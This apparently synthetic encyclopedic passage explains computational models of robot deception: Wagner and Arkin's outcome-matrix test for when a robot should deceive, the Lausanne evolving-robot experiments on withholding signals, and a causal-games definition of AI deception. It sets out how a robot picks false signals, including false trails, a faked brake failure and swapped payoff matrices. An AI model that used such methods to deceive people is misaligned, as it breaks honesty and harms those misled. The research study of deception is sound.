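# Computational models for deciding when and how a robot should deceive

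## What robot deception means and which theories the first models used

Robot deception is the part of robotics that studies machines that mislead people, animals or other robots. Wagner and Arkin (2009), two roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, describe a typical case in which attackers are about to overrun a military base where a valuable robot works. If the attackers find the robot, they will gain both hardware and information, so it makes muddy tracks to one hiding place and hides in another.

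A robot may have to decide both whether to deceive and how. Some robots never face the first decision, since a robot for covert operations might deceive constantly and many others should never deceive. Wagner and Arkin focused on robots that need to deceive occasionally and must recognise when to do so. They point out that a robot that deceives too often may seem unreliable or malicious, while one that cannot deceive may lack a means of survival when it meets an opponent. Their 2009 paper dealt with whether to deceive. In *Acting Deceptively* (2011), they turned to choosing a false signal and tested their method on robots playing hide-and-seek.

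The deceiver is the agent that sends the false signal, and the mark is the agent it tries to mislead. The signal is called a false communication. It can be speech, a movement, a sound, a source of heat or a line of tracks in the mud, as long as it tends to give the mark a false belief.

### Deception with and without intent

Wagner and Arkin took their definition of deception from the study of animals. *The evolution of deception* (Bond and Robinson, 1988) defines it as "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". This definition requires falsehood and benefit, regardless of what the communicator wants, knows or plans.

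That omission appealed to Wagner and Arkin, who wanted an account broad enough to cover insects, people and robots. They considered several alternatives, including McCleskey's, which makes deception a deliberate action for a specific purpose, and Whaley's, which ties it to the intent to manipulate someone. In another, by the game theorists Ettinger and Jehiel, a deceiver chooses actions to manipulate beliefs and then exploits the mistaken inferences. Such definitions fit a general planning a feint, but they fit poorly with the many passive and unintentional deceptions that biologists describe.

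Camouflage counts as deception under the broader definition. Wagner and Arkin divide an act of deception into five steps: the deceiver selects a false communication and transmits it, and the mark receives it, interprets it and chooses an action under its influence. All five occur when a predator looks at a grasshopper with the colours and shape of mossy rock. The grasshopper's biology "selects" the signal, light carries it to the predator, and the predator sees rock and moss, concludes that there is no grasshopper and does not strike. The grasshopper does not need to plan this or know that predators exist.

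The same example led Wagner and Arkin to the central thesis of their 2011 paper, that a deceiver needs specific knowledge of its mark. Colour camouflage works only on a mark that sees colour, and a robot that navigates by infrared would detect a warm body against cold rock however well their colours matched. The knowledge need not be explicit, since natural selection has fitted the grasshopper's disguise to its predators' eyesight. A robot has no such evolutionary history, so it needs a partner model, a stored description of the mark that includes its features, available actions and preferences.

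*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines deception more strictly, as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. The paper uses structural causal games, which are diagrams of a game whose arrows show what causes what and what each agent can observe. In these games, an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition when S intentionally causes T's decision, T has a false belief about the proposition, and S does not believe the proposition. In the paper's example, a war game, S may be strong or weak, and T does best to attack only if S retreats. A weak S that stands its ground leads T to believe falsely that S is strong, so T does not attack.

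The definition describes intention only in terms of behaviour, using a counterfactual test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed anyway, the agent would no longer mind switching to some other course of action. For example, the weak S stands its ground to stop T from attacking. If T were certain not to attack, S would have no more reason to stand than to retreat.

Two hypothetical cases show how the definitions differ. In the first, a robot lays tracks to the left corridor of a building and hides in the right one. It would not have laid them if the seeker were going to search the left corridor anyway, so it intends the seeker's choice. If the tracks fool the seeker, this is deception under both definitions. In the second, a robot always takes the same route to its hiding place in the right corridor, and would do so whatever the seeker did. Its wheels shed their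 mud as it passes the left corridor, so it leaves no tracks after that. If the mud regularly sends seekers the wrong way, the robot deceives by Bond and Robinson's definition but not by the causal-games definition.

The two definitions also differ on whether the deceiver must benefit. A robot that told a frightened patient a comforting lie to get the patient to take a medicine, with nothing to gain for itself, could satisfy the causal-games definition but not Bond and Robinson's. Because Bond and Robinson require only that the signal tend to benefit the sender, a false trail still counts as deception under their definition even if one seeker ignores it and never forms a false belief.

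The choice of definition matters little for the robots that Wagner and Arkin built, because those robots pick a signal for its predicted effect on the mark, which is close to what the stricter definition requires. It matters much more for machines that nobody programmed to deceive, whose false signals come from evolution, learning or the pursuit of some other goal. Bond and Robinson's definition counts these cases as deception, though it also counts a muddy wheel.

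### Outcome matrices and the two-corridor game

To decide whether to lay a false trail, a robot needs to represent what each agent stands to gain or lose. Wagner and Arkin used the outcome matrix, a table that gives these gains and losses for every combination of the agents' actions. Formally, it consists of a finite set of agents, a set of available actions for each agent, and a function for each agent that assigns a number to every combination of actions. The number is the agent's reward minus its cost. It has no unit, and zero means that the combination leaves the agent neither better nor worse off.

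In a simple hide-and-seek game, for example, the hider goes into the left or right corridor, and the seeker has time to search only one. If they choose different corridors, the hider gets 1 and the seeker gets −1. If they choose the same corridor, the payoffs are reversed.

| | Hider goes left | Hider goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeker searches left** | hider −1, seeker 1 | hider 1, seeker −1 |
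| **Seeker searches right** | hider 1, seeker −1 | hider −1, seeker 1 |

Wagner and Arkin used the same game in 2009 with payoffs of 18 and 2, and in 2011 they used versions with payoffs of 10 and −10, which they described as arbitrary. The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values, since for many purposes a robot needs to know only which action has the highest payoff.

The seeker does not know which column it is in. Let *p* be its estimate of the probability that the hider went left. Searching left then has an expected payoff of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, and searching right has an expected payoff of 1 − 2*p*. The seeker should therefore search left whenever *p* is above one half. With no evidence, *p* is one half, so the seeker may as well toss a coin, and both agents average zero.

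Tracks change *p* but not the payoffs in the table. If the hider is on the right, honest tracks push *p* towards 0, send the seeker right and lose the hider a point. Tracks to the left raise *p*. If the seeker follows them 80% of the time, the hider averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, compared with 0 when there are no tracks. If the seeker ignores the tracks and tosses its coin as before, the hider again averages 0. A seeker that recognises the trick will go to the right-hand corridor, leaving the hider worse off than if it had made no tracks.

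All of this assumes that the robot's matrix already contains the right numbers. Those are easy to supply for an invented game, but in the field the robot would have to estimate how much the seeker wants to find it and which actions the seeker can take. Wagner and Arkin (2008), in *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction*, explicitly assumed that some method for filling in the matrix exists. Their later work used an earlier algorithm of Wagner's that builds a model of the partner over repeated interactions, but that algorithm had worked only for partners whose characteristics stay fixed.

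### Interdependence theory and its four dimensions

A matrix records the stakes in one encounter. Wagner and Arkin needed a way to compare matrices so that they could say which kinds of encounter give a robot reason to deceive, and they found it in interdependence theory, from social psychology. The theory, which Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in its mature form in 1978, starts from the claim that people adjust their behaviour to the pattern of rewards and costs they perceive in a situation. Kelley and Thibaut analysed many of these patterns and arranged them in a four-dimensional space, in which a quarrel, a sale and a joint rescue each have a location.

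This tradition treats hide-and-seek as a distinct kind of situation. Kelley, Holmes and colleagues (2003), in *Conflicting Mutual Joint Control*, describe a "match or mismatch" situation in which a younger brother wants to be wherever his older brother is, and the older brother wants to be somewhere else. They find the same structure throughout sport. For example, a baseball batter wants the bat to go where the ball is, and then wants the ball to go where the fielders are not. The two-corridor game is a numerical version of this situation.

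The method for locating a matrix begins by asking where the variation in an agent's payoffs comes from. There are three possible sources:

- **Own control** is the difference that the agent's own choice makes, averaged over what the partner might do.
- **Partner control** is the difference that the partner's choice makes, averaged over what the agent might do.
- **Joint control** is the difference that depends on how the two choices combine.

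For the hider in the two-corridor game, the first two are zero. Going left gives the hider −1 or 1 depending on the seeker's choice, an average of 0, and so does going right. The seeker's choice alone doesn't change the hider's average outcome either. The hider's outcome depends only on whether the two choices match. It is −1 when they match and 1 when they differ, so the hider's joint control is −1 − 1 = −2. For the seeker, the same calculation gives 2.

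Dependence is the share of an agent's variation that does not come from its own control. Writing the three quantities as BC, PC and JC, after Wagner and Arkin's abbreviations, the formula is

dependence = (PC² + JC²) / (BC² + PC² + JC²).

For the hider this is 4/4, or 1, the highest possible value. Correspondence measures how far the two agents' interests agree. Its formula multiplies together the quantities through which each agent's choices affect both of them, so that effects in the same direction count as agreement and effects in opposite directions count as conflict. With *h* for the hider and *s* for the seeker, it is

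correspondence = 2(BC*h* × PC*s* + BC*s* × PC*h* + JC*h* × JC*s*) / (the sum of all six squares).

In the two-corridor game only the joint terms survive, and the result is 2 × (−4) / 8 = −1, complete conflict.

These two formulas come from Kelley and Thibaut. Wagner and Arkin supplied their own formulas for the other two dimensions, basis of control and symmetry. Basis of control describes how the agents affect each other. It ranges from exchange, as in buying and selling, where each agent has something to give the other, to coordination, as when two rescuers have to lift a victim together. Symmetry compares how much each agent depends on the other.

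| Dimension | Range | Two-corridor game |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | 0 (independent) to 1 (fully dependent) | 1 for both agents |
| Correspondence | −1 (interests conflict) to 1 (interests agree) | −1 |
| Basis of control | −1 (exchange) to 1 (coordination) | undefined with payoffs of 1 and −1 |
| Symmetry | −1 or 1 (only one agent depends on the other) to 0 (equal dependence) | 0 |

The table has a gap because Wagner and Arkin's formula for basis of control divides by the square of the sum of all the payoffs, and in the two-corridor game that sum is zero. With their own payoffs of 18 and 2, the formula gives 0.64, towards the coordination end, which makes sense because each agent's result depends entirely on how the two choices fit together. But adding the same amount to every payoff should not change the kind of situation, and here it does. The flaw did not affect the later work on deception,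 because Wagner and Arkin's numerical test for when to deceive uses only dependence and correspondence.

Cases where deception would be pointless show most clearly why those two should matter. The 2008 paper describes a hypothetical toxic spill with five hazards to clear and two victims to rescue. An autonomous robot prefers clearing hazards, and a person operating a second robot prefers rescuing victims. If the jobs are separate, each gets the same result whatever the other does, so the robot's dependence is 0 and it would gain nothing by misleading the operator. If the victims need cleaning before anyone can move them, the two have to work on the same task or both get nothing. The robot's dependence rises to about 0.8, but correspondence is about 0.7, so the robot would hurt itself by sending its partner to the wrong task. In the two-corridor game, by contrast, the hider's result depends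 on the seeker, and the seeker wants the opposite.

### How this differs from game theory

An outcome matrix is the same object that game theorists call a game in normal form, and Wagner and Arkin borrowed much of their notation from game theory. The two theories use the matrix for different purposes. Game theory is used to work out what rational players would choose. In the two-corridor game, each player should pick a corridor at random, with equal chances. If the seeker favoured the left even slightly, the hider would do better on the right, and the seeker would then do better to change its preference. Equal chances are the only choice that gives neither player a reason to change, and each then averages zero.

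This answer leaves little room for false trails. A perfectly rational seeker knows that the hider gains by misdirection, so it ignores tracks that the hider could have laid anywhere. A hider that expects to be disbelieved might lay honest tracks as a double bluff, but the seeker might anticipate that too, and the reasoning can continue without end. Wagner and Arkin acknowledge this regress and avoid it by giving the deceiver a model of one particular mark, which may well take muddy tracks at face value. Game theory can also represent players with mistaken or incomplete information, and Wagner and Arkin use its notation for private knowledge and beliefs. But the standard solution for fully rational opponents doesn't help a robot predict whether a particular seeker will follow a particular set of tracks.

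Interdependence theory describes the situations agents face and how people tend to behave in them. Critics said it treated people as rational maximisers and left no room for altruism. Wagner and Arkin report Kelley's reply that the theory assumes neither rationality nor maximisation, and that people often transform a given situation into a different one before they act. An altruist acts as though the partner's payoffs were his own, while a competitive person considers only the difference between the two payoffs. An older brother who secretly wants to be found is playing the two-corridor game with the payoffs swapped, so he would leave true tracks.

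Wagner and Arkin turned several of these transformations into rules for a robot and tested them on random matrices with payoffs between 0 and 24. The simulated partner always went for its own highest payoff. In 1,000 of the matrices, the robot depended heavily on its partner and their interests did not align. The most successful rule for these matrices was to choose the action with the best guaranteed result, which earned the robot 14.79 on average. Going for the highest payoff earned 14.27, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

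In any case, caution would not help the hider in the two-corridor game, because the worst result is −1 in both corridors. No rule based only on the payoffs can favor one corridor over the other. To do better than a coin toss, the hider has to influence where the seeker looks.

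## Robots that evolved to withhold information, 2007–2009

A robot can influence where others search without an outcome matrix or a partner model. Two years before Wagner and Arkin published their first paper on deception, a team of roboticists and biologists in Lausanne put groups of robots in an arena with food and poison and gave each robot a blue light. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) did not program any use for the light, but let the robots' controllers evolve to find out when it would come to carry useful information. In one of four conditions, robots with lights did worse than robots without them, and the team called this deceptive signalling. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) re-examined that condition in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* and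 instead described the robots as hiding information.

### The arena, the controller and the selection procedure

Each trial began with ten robots at random positions in a square arena three metres across. Food stood near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off red light that robots could see from anywhere, so a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under each, which was grey for food and black for poison.

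The controller was a simple neural network with ten inputs and three outputs. One input registered food and another registered poison. Each faded by 5% every 50 milliseconds once the robot left the paper, which gave the robot a memory of a second or two. The other eight inputs recorded how much red and blue light appeared in each quarter of the camera's all-round view. Each output was a weighted sum of the inputs, recalculated every 50 milliseconds. Two outputs drove the robot's tracks, and the third switched on the blue light when it was above zero. The 30 weights made up the robot's genome. The 2009 study added a constant eleventh input, which brought the total to 33 weights.

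A robot gained one point for every 50 milliseconds on the food's paper and lost one for every 50 milliseconds on the poison's. Each robot's score covered ten one-minute trials. Lighting up did not directly affect the score. However, only eight robots could fit around the food at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away, so a robot whose light drew others to the food could end up with fewer points.

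Each population contained 100 groups of ten robots, with random weights in the first generation. After every generation, the program kept the genomes of 200 of the 1,000 robots, paired them at random, occasionally swapped sections between paired genomes, and mutated each bit with a probability of 1%. Each run lasted 500 generations, and the team did 20 runs for each condition. The robots evolved in a physics simulation, but the evolved controllers produced the same behaviour in real robots.

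The four conditions combined two kinds of group with two methods of selection. Each group consisted of either ten robots with identical genomes or ten unrelated robots. The program then selected either the 200 robots with the best individual scores or every member of the 20 best groups. When it selected unrelated robots individually, groupmates competed with each other for places in the next generation. In the other three conditions, a robot that helped its group could also help pass on its own genome.

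### Honest signals among relatives, and a puzzle among rivals

The team compared each condition with control populations whose lights did not work. *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009), a doctoral thesis that covers both experiments, reports that working lights raised the average score in three conditions, by 7.1% to 16.7%. Among identical robots under group selection, 12 of the 20 populations evolved to light up at the food and approach blue light. The other eight evolved to light up at the poison, and in seven of those the robots avoided blue light. Populations that signalled food scored about 30% higher than those that signalled poison. Even so, no population in this condition switched systems in the last 200 generations, because changing the signal or the response alone would have made the robots perform worse.

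Among unrelated robots under individual selection, working lights lowered the average score by 4.7%. In all 20 populations, the robots tended to light up away from the food, and in 17 they still tended to approach blue light. Together, these habits could draw robots away from the food, but Floreano and colleagues measured them separately. They measured signalling by subtracting the share of time a robot was lit near the poison from the share near the food. To measure the response, they placed robots 50 centimetres from a stationary lit robot and checked whether they moved closer. Neither measure shows how often one robot's light actually led another to the wrong place.

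It was also unclear why robots would keep approaching a light that their rivals tended to show away from the food. Floreano and colleagues suggested that blue light had been a useful clue early in evolution, before the robots began to suppress it near food. The 2009 study tested this idea in detail.

### How the light gave the food away

Mitri and colleagues first made every robot light up at random half the time, regardless of its location, so individual flashes carried no message. As the robots evolved to find food and stay beside it, their lights became concentrated there. After the second generation, blue light was consistently stronger near the food than elsewhere, and after the ninth, the robots were consistently approaching the light. Biologists call this kind of accidental information a cue, as opposed to a signal, which has evolved because of its effect on others.

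To measure the cue, the researchers ranked the four quarters of a robot's view by how much blue light each contained. They then recorded how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on. With *p*₁ to *p*₄ for those four proportions, the calculation is

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + *p*₃ ln *p*₃ + *p*₄ ln *p*₄)

information = (1.39 − *H*) / 1.39.

*H* is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. It reaches its maximum of 1.39 when the food is equally likely to lie in any quarter, and information is then 0. If the food always lies in the brightest quarter, information is 1.

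In the main experiment, the robots' use of the light could evolve. They again began by lighting up about half the time, and information rose to a peak of 0.12 in generation 16. The index would take that value if, for example, the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time. By then a robot that lit up while feeding was attracting rivals that could push it off the food, so selection favoured robots that stayed dark there. Light emission fell, most steeply near the food. Most of the information had gone by generation 46, and after generation 52 the robots were much less likely to light up at the food than at the poison.

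### Why some information remained

The robots never entirely stopped revealing where the food was. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never lit up near food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time, and the average robot did so 13% of the time. Their responses to blue light varied just as widely. About a third avoided it, while 36.1% were more than twice as strongly attracted to it as the average robot.

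Mitri and colleagues explain this by a feedback between signalling and response. When blue light reliably indicates food, robots are strongly attracted to it, which puts a robot that lights up while feeding at a large disadvantage. As more robots stop lighting up while feeding, the light becomes a less reliable sign of food and the others respond to it less. Lighting up then does a robot little harm, so selection against it weakens, while mutation keeps producing robots that do it.

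The evidence for this feedback is suggestive but not strong. The more the robots approached blue light, the more strongly selection acted against lighting up near food, but the average correlation was only 0.13 and was statistically significant in 11 of the 20 populations. A second test cut the rates of mutation and genome-swapping a hundredfold from generation 250. Robots then lit up near food 8% of the time, compared with 12% at the normal rates, as the explanation predicts. Yet their light gave no less information about the food's location, because the robots had also become better foragers and gathered so densely around the food that even occasional flashes were enough to mark the place.

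### Withholding a signal and sending a false one

In the two-corridor game, if the hider withholds information by wiping away its tracks, the seeker has an even chance of choosing the right corridor. If the hider instead signals falsely by laying a convincing false trail, the seeker is more likely to choose the wrong corridor than the right one.

The information index cannot distinguish these cases. If the food always lay in the *darkest* quarter of the view, the index would also be 1, although a robot that followed the light would go the wrong way every time. Telling the cases apart requires knowing whether robots did worse by responding to the light than they would have by ignoring it.

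Mitri's thesis defines a deceptive signal as one that evolved because it leaves receivers worse off than individuals that do not receive it. Mitri concludes that, by this definition, the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other". Two findings support this conclusion. First, the robots mostly evolved to light up less at the food, which is concealment. Second, in the last generations, robots slightly attracted to blue light had the highest average score, although robots that ignored it did about as well. If the light had mainly misled robots, selection should have turned attraction into avoidance.

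The 4.7% loss is harder to explain by concealment alone, because the control robots scored higher even though they had no lights and so no information to lose. Mitri attributes the loss to the 2.3% of robots with extreme responses to blue light, which averaged 0.01 on a scale where the best-performing robots averaged 0.29. But so few robots would lower the average by only about 2%, roughly half the loss.

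A follow-up, *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2010), raises the same difficulty. Its experiments included populations that could light up but could not see blue light. Among unrelated robots, those that could see blue light scored lower than those that could not. Seeing it must have done some harm, but the experiments do not establish whether rivals' lights lured robots to the wrong place or the robots reacted badly to them.

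The nearest thing to false signalling in these experiments was the blue light that unrelated robots emitted away from the food, including at the poison, while other robots still tended to approach blue light. A rival that followed such a light to the poison would have been misled, regardless of the light's average effect. Later accounts made the false signalling sound more definite. Wagner and Arkin wrote that the robots signalled that they were near food when they were not. Discover's *Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie* described "cheater" robots that passed the poison off as food and then ate in the dark. Most robots did eat in the dark, but by then blue light was such a weak guide to food that emitting it at the poison barely signalled that food was there.

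### What the robots did without a model of another mind

The Lausanne robots evolved to conceal food from rivals, and sometimes to show light where it could mislead them. They did this without being able to imagine how a rival would interpret and react to their actions, which fooling someone requires, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Robots learn deceptive behaviors from squirrels*. Their inputs covered coloured light and the paper beneath them, and nothing in their 30 or so weights described what another robot knew or wanted.

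This concealment depended on whether other robots could see the light. In the blind populations, where no robot could see blue light, lighting up beside the food attracted no others, so selection did not act against it. Among unrelated robots, the lights of blind ones remained a more reliable guide to food than the lights of those that could see.

An individual robot, however, would fail the test of intention in the causal-games definition. Its weights stayed fixed during its life, so a robot that had evolved to turn off its light at the food would do so even if its rivals were certain to stay away. Behavior adjusted across generations, as the program tried half a million controllers in each population and discarded most of them.

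The outcome also depended on how the researchers set up the competition. The same kind of controller evolved helpful signals when groupmates were genetically identical or when selection acted on whole groups. The follow-up tested five levels of relatedness and found that signals were more reliable among closer relatives. *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling* reports a selection experiment on bacteria in which chemical signalling likewise weakened as relatedness fell. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, considers evolving robots valuable for generating and testing such hypotheses, but seriously limited for deeper questions about evolution.

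The experiments offer much less evidence about robots that reason, whether they use a partner model or are planners that arrive at deception while pursuing another goal. The Lausanne robots never had to judge whether a particular rival would believe a signal, or compare a false signal with silence before choosing. If a new kind of rival had ignored blue light and followed tracks, no robot could have worked out a new way to hide during its ten one-minute trials, and only later generations could have adapted.

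## The 2009–2011 test for when a robot should deceive

At a conference in Daejeon, South Korea, in December 2009, Wagner and Arkin presented a test that lets a robot judge from the payoffs whether a particular encounter gives it a reason to deceive, which the Lausanne robots could not do. The robot has a reason to deceive another agent if its own result depends on what that agent does and their interests conflict. In the 2011 article, the same test became the first stage of the procedure for choosing a false signal.

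### Why conflict and dependence

Wagner and Arkin derived both conditions from Bond and Robinson's definition of deception as a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. They inferred the conflict condition from the word "false". If two agents want the same thing, a true signal should help them both, so the sender has no use for a false one. A robot that benefits from a false signal must therefore be in conflict with the agent that receives it.

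They derived the dependence condition from the word "benefit." A false signal works by changing what the mark does, so if nothing the mark does affects the robot's payoff, the robot gains nothing by fooling it. For example, a robot that would lose nothing by being found has no reason to lay a false trail.

The inference from benefit to dependence is hard to fault. The inference from falsehood to conflict is weaker, because a false signal can also help its sender when the two agents' interests mostly agree, or help the mark, as when a lie comforts a frightened patient. Roboticists later studied deception that helps the mark. In a later chapter, *Lies and Deception*, Wagner dealt with such cases by narrowing the definition. He defined a deceptive lie as one that benefits the liar and disadvantages the hearer, whereas a white lie is "prosocial" and so not deceptive. Conflict is therefore part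 of Wagner's definition but not of Bond and Robinson's, which includes no disadvantage to the mark.

Wagner and Arkin called their conditions necessary but not sufficient. The robot must also be able to produce a false signal that will influence the particular mark in the robot's favour. For example, a robot on dry concrete may meet the conditions but be unable to lay muddy tracks.

### How the robot runs the test

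The robot starts with a model of itself and a partner model of the mark, each of which contains a list of actions and a set of payoffs. It then takes three steps:

1. It builds the outcome matrix, listing its own actions along one side and the mark's along the other, and fills in both agents' payoffs for every combination.
2. It calculates the matrix's position in interdependence space and takes from it the robot's dependence and the correspondence between the two agents.
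3. It compares these two values with two constants, *k*₁ and *k*₂, and returns "true" if

dependence > *k*₁ and correspondence < *k*₂.

In the 2009 paper, Wagner and Arkin set *k*₁ at 0.66 and *k*₂ at −0.33, which mark off roughly the top third of the dependence scale and the bottom third of the correspondence scale. They described the constants as specific to the application and gave no method for choosing them.

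### Hide-and-seek, a rescue and a battery

The two-corridor game, with a dependence of 1 for the hider and a correspondence of −1, passes as clearly as any game can.

Now suppose, as an illustration, that the robot in the corridor has broken down and the other robot is coming to repair it. Each gets 1 if they end up in the same corridor and −1 if they do not. As before, neither robot's choice matters on its own, so only joint control is left. For each robot it is 1 − (−1) = 2. The two values are

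dependence = 2² / 2² = 1

correspondence = 2(2 × 2) / (2² + 2²) = 1.

Dependence is as high as in hide-and-seek, but correspondence is now far above −0.33, so the robot returns "false". An honest trail also has the highest expected payoff. If the repair robot follows tracks 80% of the time, an honest trail earns the broken robot 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 on average. A false trail earns it −0.6, and no trail earns it 0.

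Conflict alone is not enough to justify deception. For example, two robots share a charging room with one battery left, and only the first robot can reach it. If the first robot takes the battery, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If it leaves the battery, the payoffs are reversed. The second robot's actions don't affect either payoff. Correspondence is −1, as in hide-and-seek, but the first robot's dependence is 0, so it would gain nothing from a false signal.

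| Situation | Dependence | Correspondence | Reason to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | 1 | −1 | yes |
| Rescue | 1 | 1 | no |
| Last battery | 0 | −1 | no |

### Five standard games

Wagner and Arkin applied the test to five well-known games to see whether it picked out the situations in which people tend to deceive. In each game, both agents choose whether to cooperate, and both face the same payoffs. The table lists one agent's payoff for each combination of choices, the two dimensions, and Wagner and Arkin's verdict.

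| Game | Both cooperate | Only the partner cooperates | Only the agent cooperates | Neither cooperates | Dependence | Correspondence | Deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | no |
| Competitive | 6 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0.5 | −1.0 | yes |
| Trust | 12 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | no |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 8 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | −0.8 | yes |
| Chicken | 8 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | depends |

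Wagner and Arkin compared the test's results with everyday examples. Teammates seldom deceive each other, whereas poker players do so constantly. Lending money to a friend is a trust game, and police and military encounters can resemble a prisoner's dilemma. These comparisons rest on their own sense of when people deceive. In 2011 they called for an experiment to check whether a random sample of people would pick the same situations as the test. Wagner and Robinette's *Towards Robots that Trust* describes a later human-subject study, by Wagner and a colleague, of the corresponding conditions for trust.

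Two of the verdicts do not follow from the numbers. The competitive game has a dependence of 0.5, which is below the 2009 threshold of 0.66, so a robot using that threshold would return "false". One manuscript of *Acting Deceptively* keeps both the threshold and the verdict. Another sets the threshold at 0.49, just low enough for the competitive game to pass. This change fixes the table, but the desired answer then determined the threshold, so the table is not independent evidence that the threshold is right.

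The other doubtful verdict is for chicken, in which each agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The matrix in the table has the same dependence and correspondence as the trust game, and its correspondence of 0.2 is too high for either version of the test. Wagner and Arkin explained their "depends" by saying that deception becomes worthwhile if the risky action has a much higher payoff than the safe one. Other versions of chicken pass. For example, if each agent gets 5 when both play safe, and an agent that plays safe alone gets 1, dependence is 0.90 and correspondence is −0.36.

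Even the version in the table can reward deception. For example, two robots might reach a narrow doorway from opposite sides, where giving way is the safe action and pushing on is the risky one. If one robot falsely signals that its brakes have failed, a partner that believes it will give way, since a payoff of 4 is better than the 0 from a collision. The deceiver then goes through first and gets 12, compared with 8 if both had been cautious. This false communication benefits the communicator in a situation that fails the test, so with these thresholds the conditions are not strictly necessary.

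The competitive game and the prisoner's dilemma raise the opposite problem, because they pass the test even though the most obvious lie would be useless in them. In both, an agent does better by refusing to cooperate whatever its partner does, by 6 points in the competitive game and 4 in the dilemma. Convincing the mark that the deceiver was about to cooperate would change nothing, because the mark would refuse anyway. To gain anything, the deceiver would have to mislead the mark about the payoffs, whereas in hide-and-seek a false belief about where the robot is hiding is enough.

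### The simulation on 1,000 matrices

To find out whether recognising these situations pays, Wagner and Arkin filled 1,000 outcome matrices with random numbers and presented them to two simulated agents, a deceiver and a mark. Each agent had two unnamed actions. No robot moved, and the simulation did not model how a signal would reach the mark. The experiment had three conditions:

- **No deception.** Both agents looked at the true matrix and chose the action that maximised their own payoff.
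- **Perfect deception.** The deceiver ran the test on each matrix. If the matrix failed, both agents behaved as in the first condition. If it passed, the deceiver replaced the matrix that the mark saw with a false one, and the mark chose its best action from that. The deceiver still chose from the true matrix.
- **Deception that works 80% of the time.** The procedure was the same, except that the mark acted on the true matrix in 20% of the cases where the deceiver tried to mislead it.

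An invented matrix shows how this can help the deceiver. Suppose that each agent goes for the action that contains its own highest payoff:

| | Deceiver plays A | Deceiver plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Mark plays A** | deceiver 2, mark 18 | deceiver 15, mark 5 |
| **Mark plays B** | deceiver 18, mark 2 | deceiver 5, mark 15 |

The deceiver's highest payoff is 18, so it plays A. The mark's highest payoff is also 18, so it plays A too, and the deceiver gets 2. The matrix passes the test, with a dependence of 1 and a correspondence of −1. The deceiver therefore shows the mark a false matrix with the mark's payoffs for A and B swapped. The mark then plays B, and the deceiver gets 18. If the trick works only 80% of the time, the deceiver averages 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 2 = 14.8.

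In the simulation, 191 of the 1,000 matrices passed. Both kinds of deception earned the deceiver significantly more on average than no deception (*p* < 0.01). The deceiver behaved the same with or without deception in the other 809 matrices, so all of the gain came from those 191. The average gain in a matrix that passed was therefore about five times the average gain over all 1,000. Wagner and Arkin wanted to learn how large the benefit of deception is. They plotted the average payoffs in a bar chart, but their text gives only the significance of the differences.

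The simulation does not show what deception would have gained or lost in the 809 matrices that failed the test, because the deceiver never tried it there. A stronger experiment would have included an agent that deceived in every matrix and another that deceived in 191 chosen at random. If the agent using the test had beaten both, the experiment would have shown that the test picks the right situations. The result shows only that deceiving in the selected situations is better than never deceiving. Wagner and Arkin acknowledged that this might look trivial, given their definition of deception.

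The agents' simple way of choosing may also have exaggerated the benefit of deception. In the invented matrix, an honest agent that predicted the mark's choice of A would play B and get 15. The deceiver gets only 3 points more than that agent, but 16 more than an agent that aims for the highest payoff without considering what the mark will do. Wagner and Arkin recognised this danger in their separate hide-and-seek tests, where they left out a control condition, reasoning that even a significant improvement might only reflect a weak control.

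The 80% condition was meant to show how quickly the benefit of deception shrinks when it sometimes fails, but the experiment's design largely determined the result. When an attempt failed, the mark acted on the true matrix, just as it would have if the deceiver had never tried. Failure therefore did the deceiver no harm, and the expected gain was 80% of the gain from perfect deception. But a false trail can harm the robot if a real seeker recognises it.

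The figure of 19.1% is also a poor guide to how often deception is worthwhile, because it depends on the random numbers and the thresholds. The two manuscripts of the 2011 article both give 19.1%, although one has a dependence threshold of 0.66 and the other 0.49. Lowering the threshold can only add matrices to the count, and some of the 1,000 random matrices would very probably fall between the two values. The most likely explanation is that Wagner and Arkin corrected the threshold in the text without running the simulation again. This affects the exact percentage but not the general finding. They also conceded that, because the experiment used no particular robot, person or environment, it had not shown that its results hold for any real one.

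### What fixed thresholds leave out

A different application would need different thresholds, which Wagner and Arkin left to the designer. In their 2008 work on choosing rules of behaviour, they had divided the same space at a dependence of 0.75 and a correspondence of 0. By that division, a situation with a dependence of 0.7 would not count as highly dependent, though it would meet the dependence condition in both versions of the deception test. Any sharp boundary will also separate almost identical situations. A robot with a threshold of −0.33 may deceive when correspondence is −0.34 and stay honest when it is −0.32.

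A more basic difficulty is that dependence and correspondence are both ratios, so multiplying every payoff in a matrix by a thousand leaves them unchanged. The test therefore gives the same answer whether the robot is hiding from a child in a game or from soldiers who would capture it. A designer who wanted a robot to lie only when the stakes were high would have to add a separate rule.

The test also leaves out the cost of the signal and its chance of success. In the two-corridor game, suppose that laying a trail costs the hider an amount *c*, and that the trail sends the seeker into the wrong corridor with probability *q*. The hider's average payoff is then

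*q* − (1 − *q*) − *c* = 2*q* − 1 − *c*.

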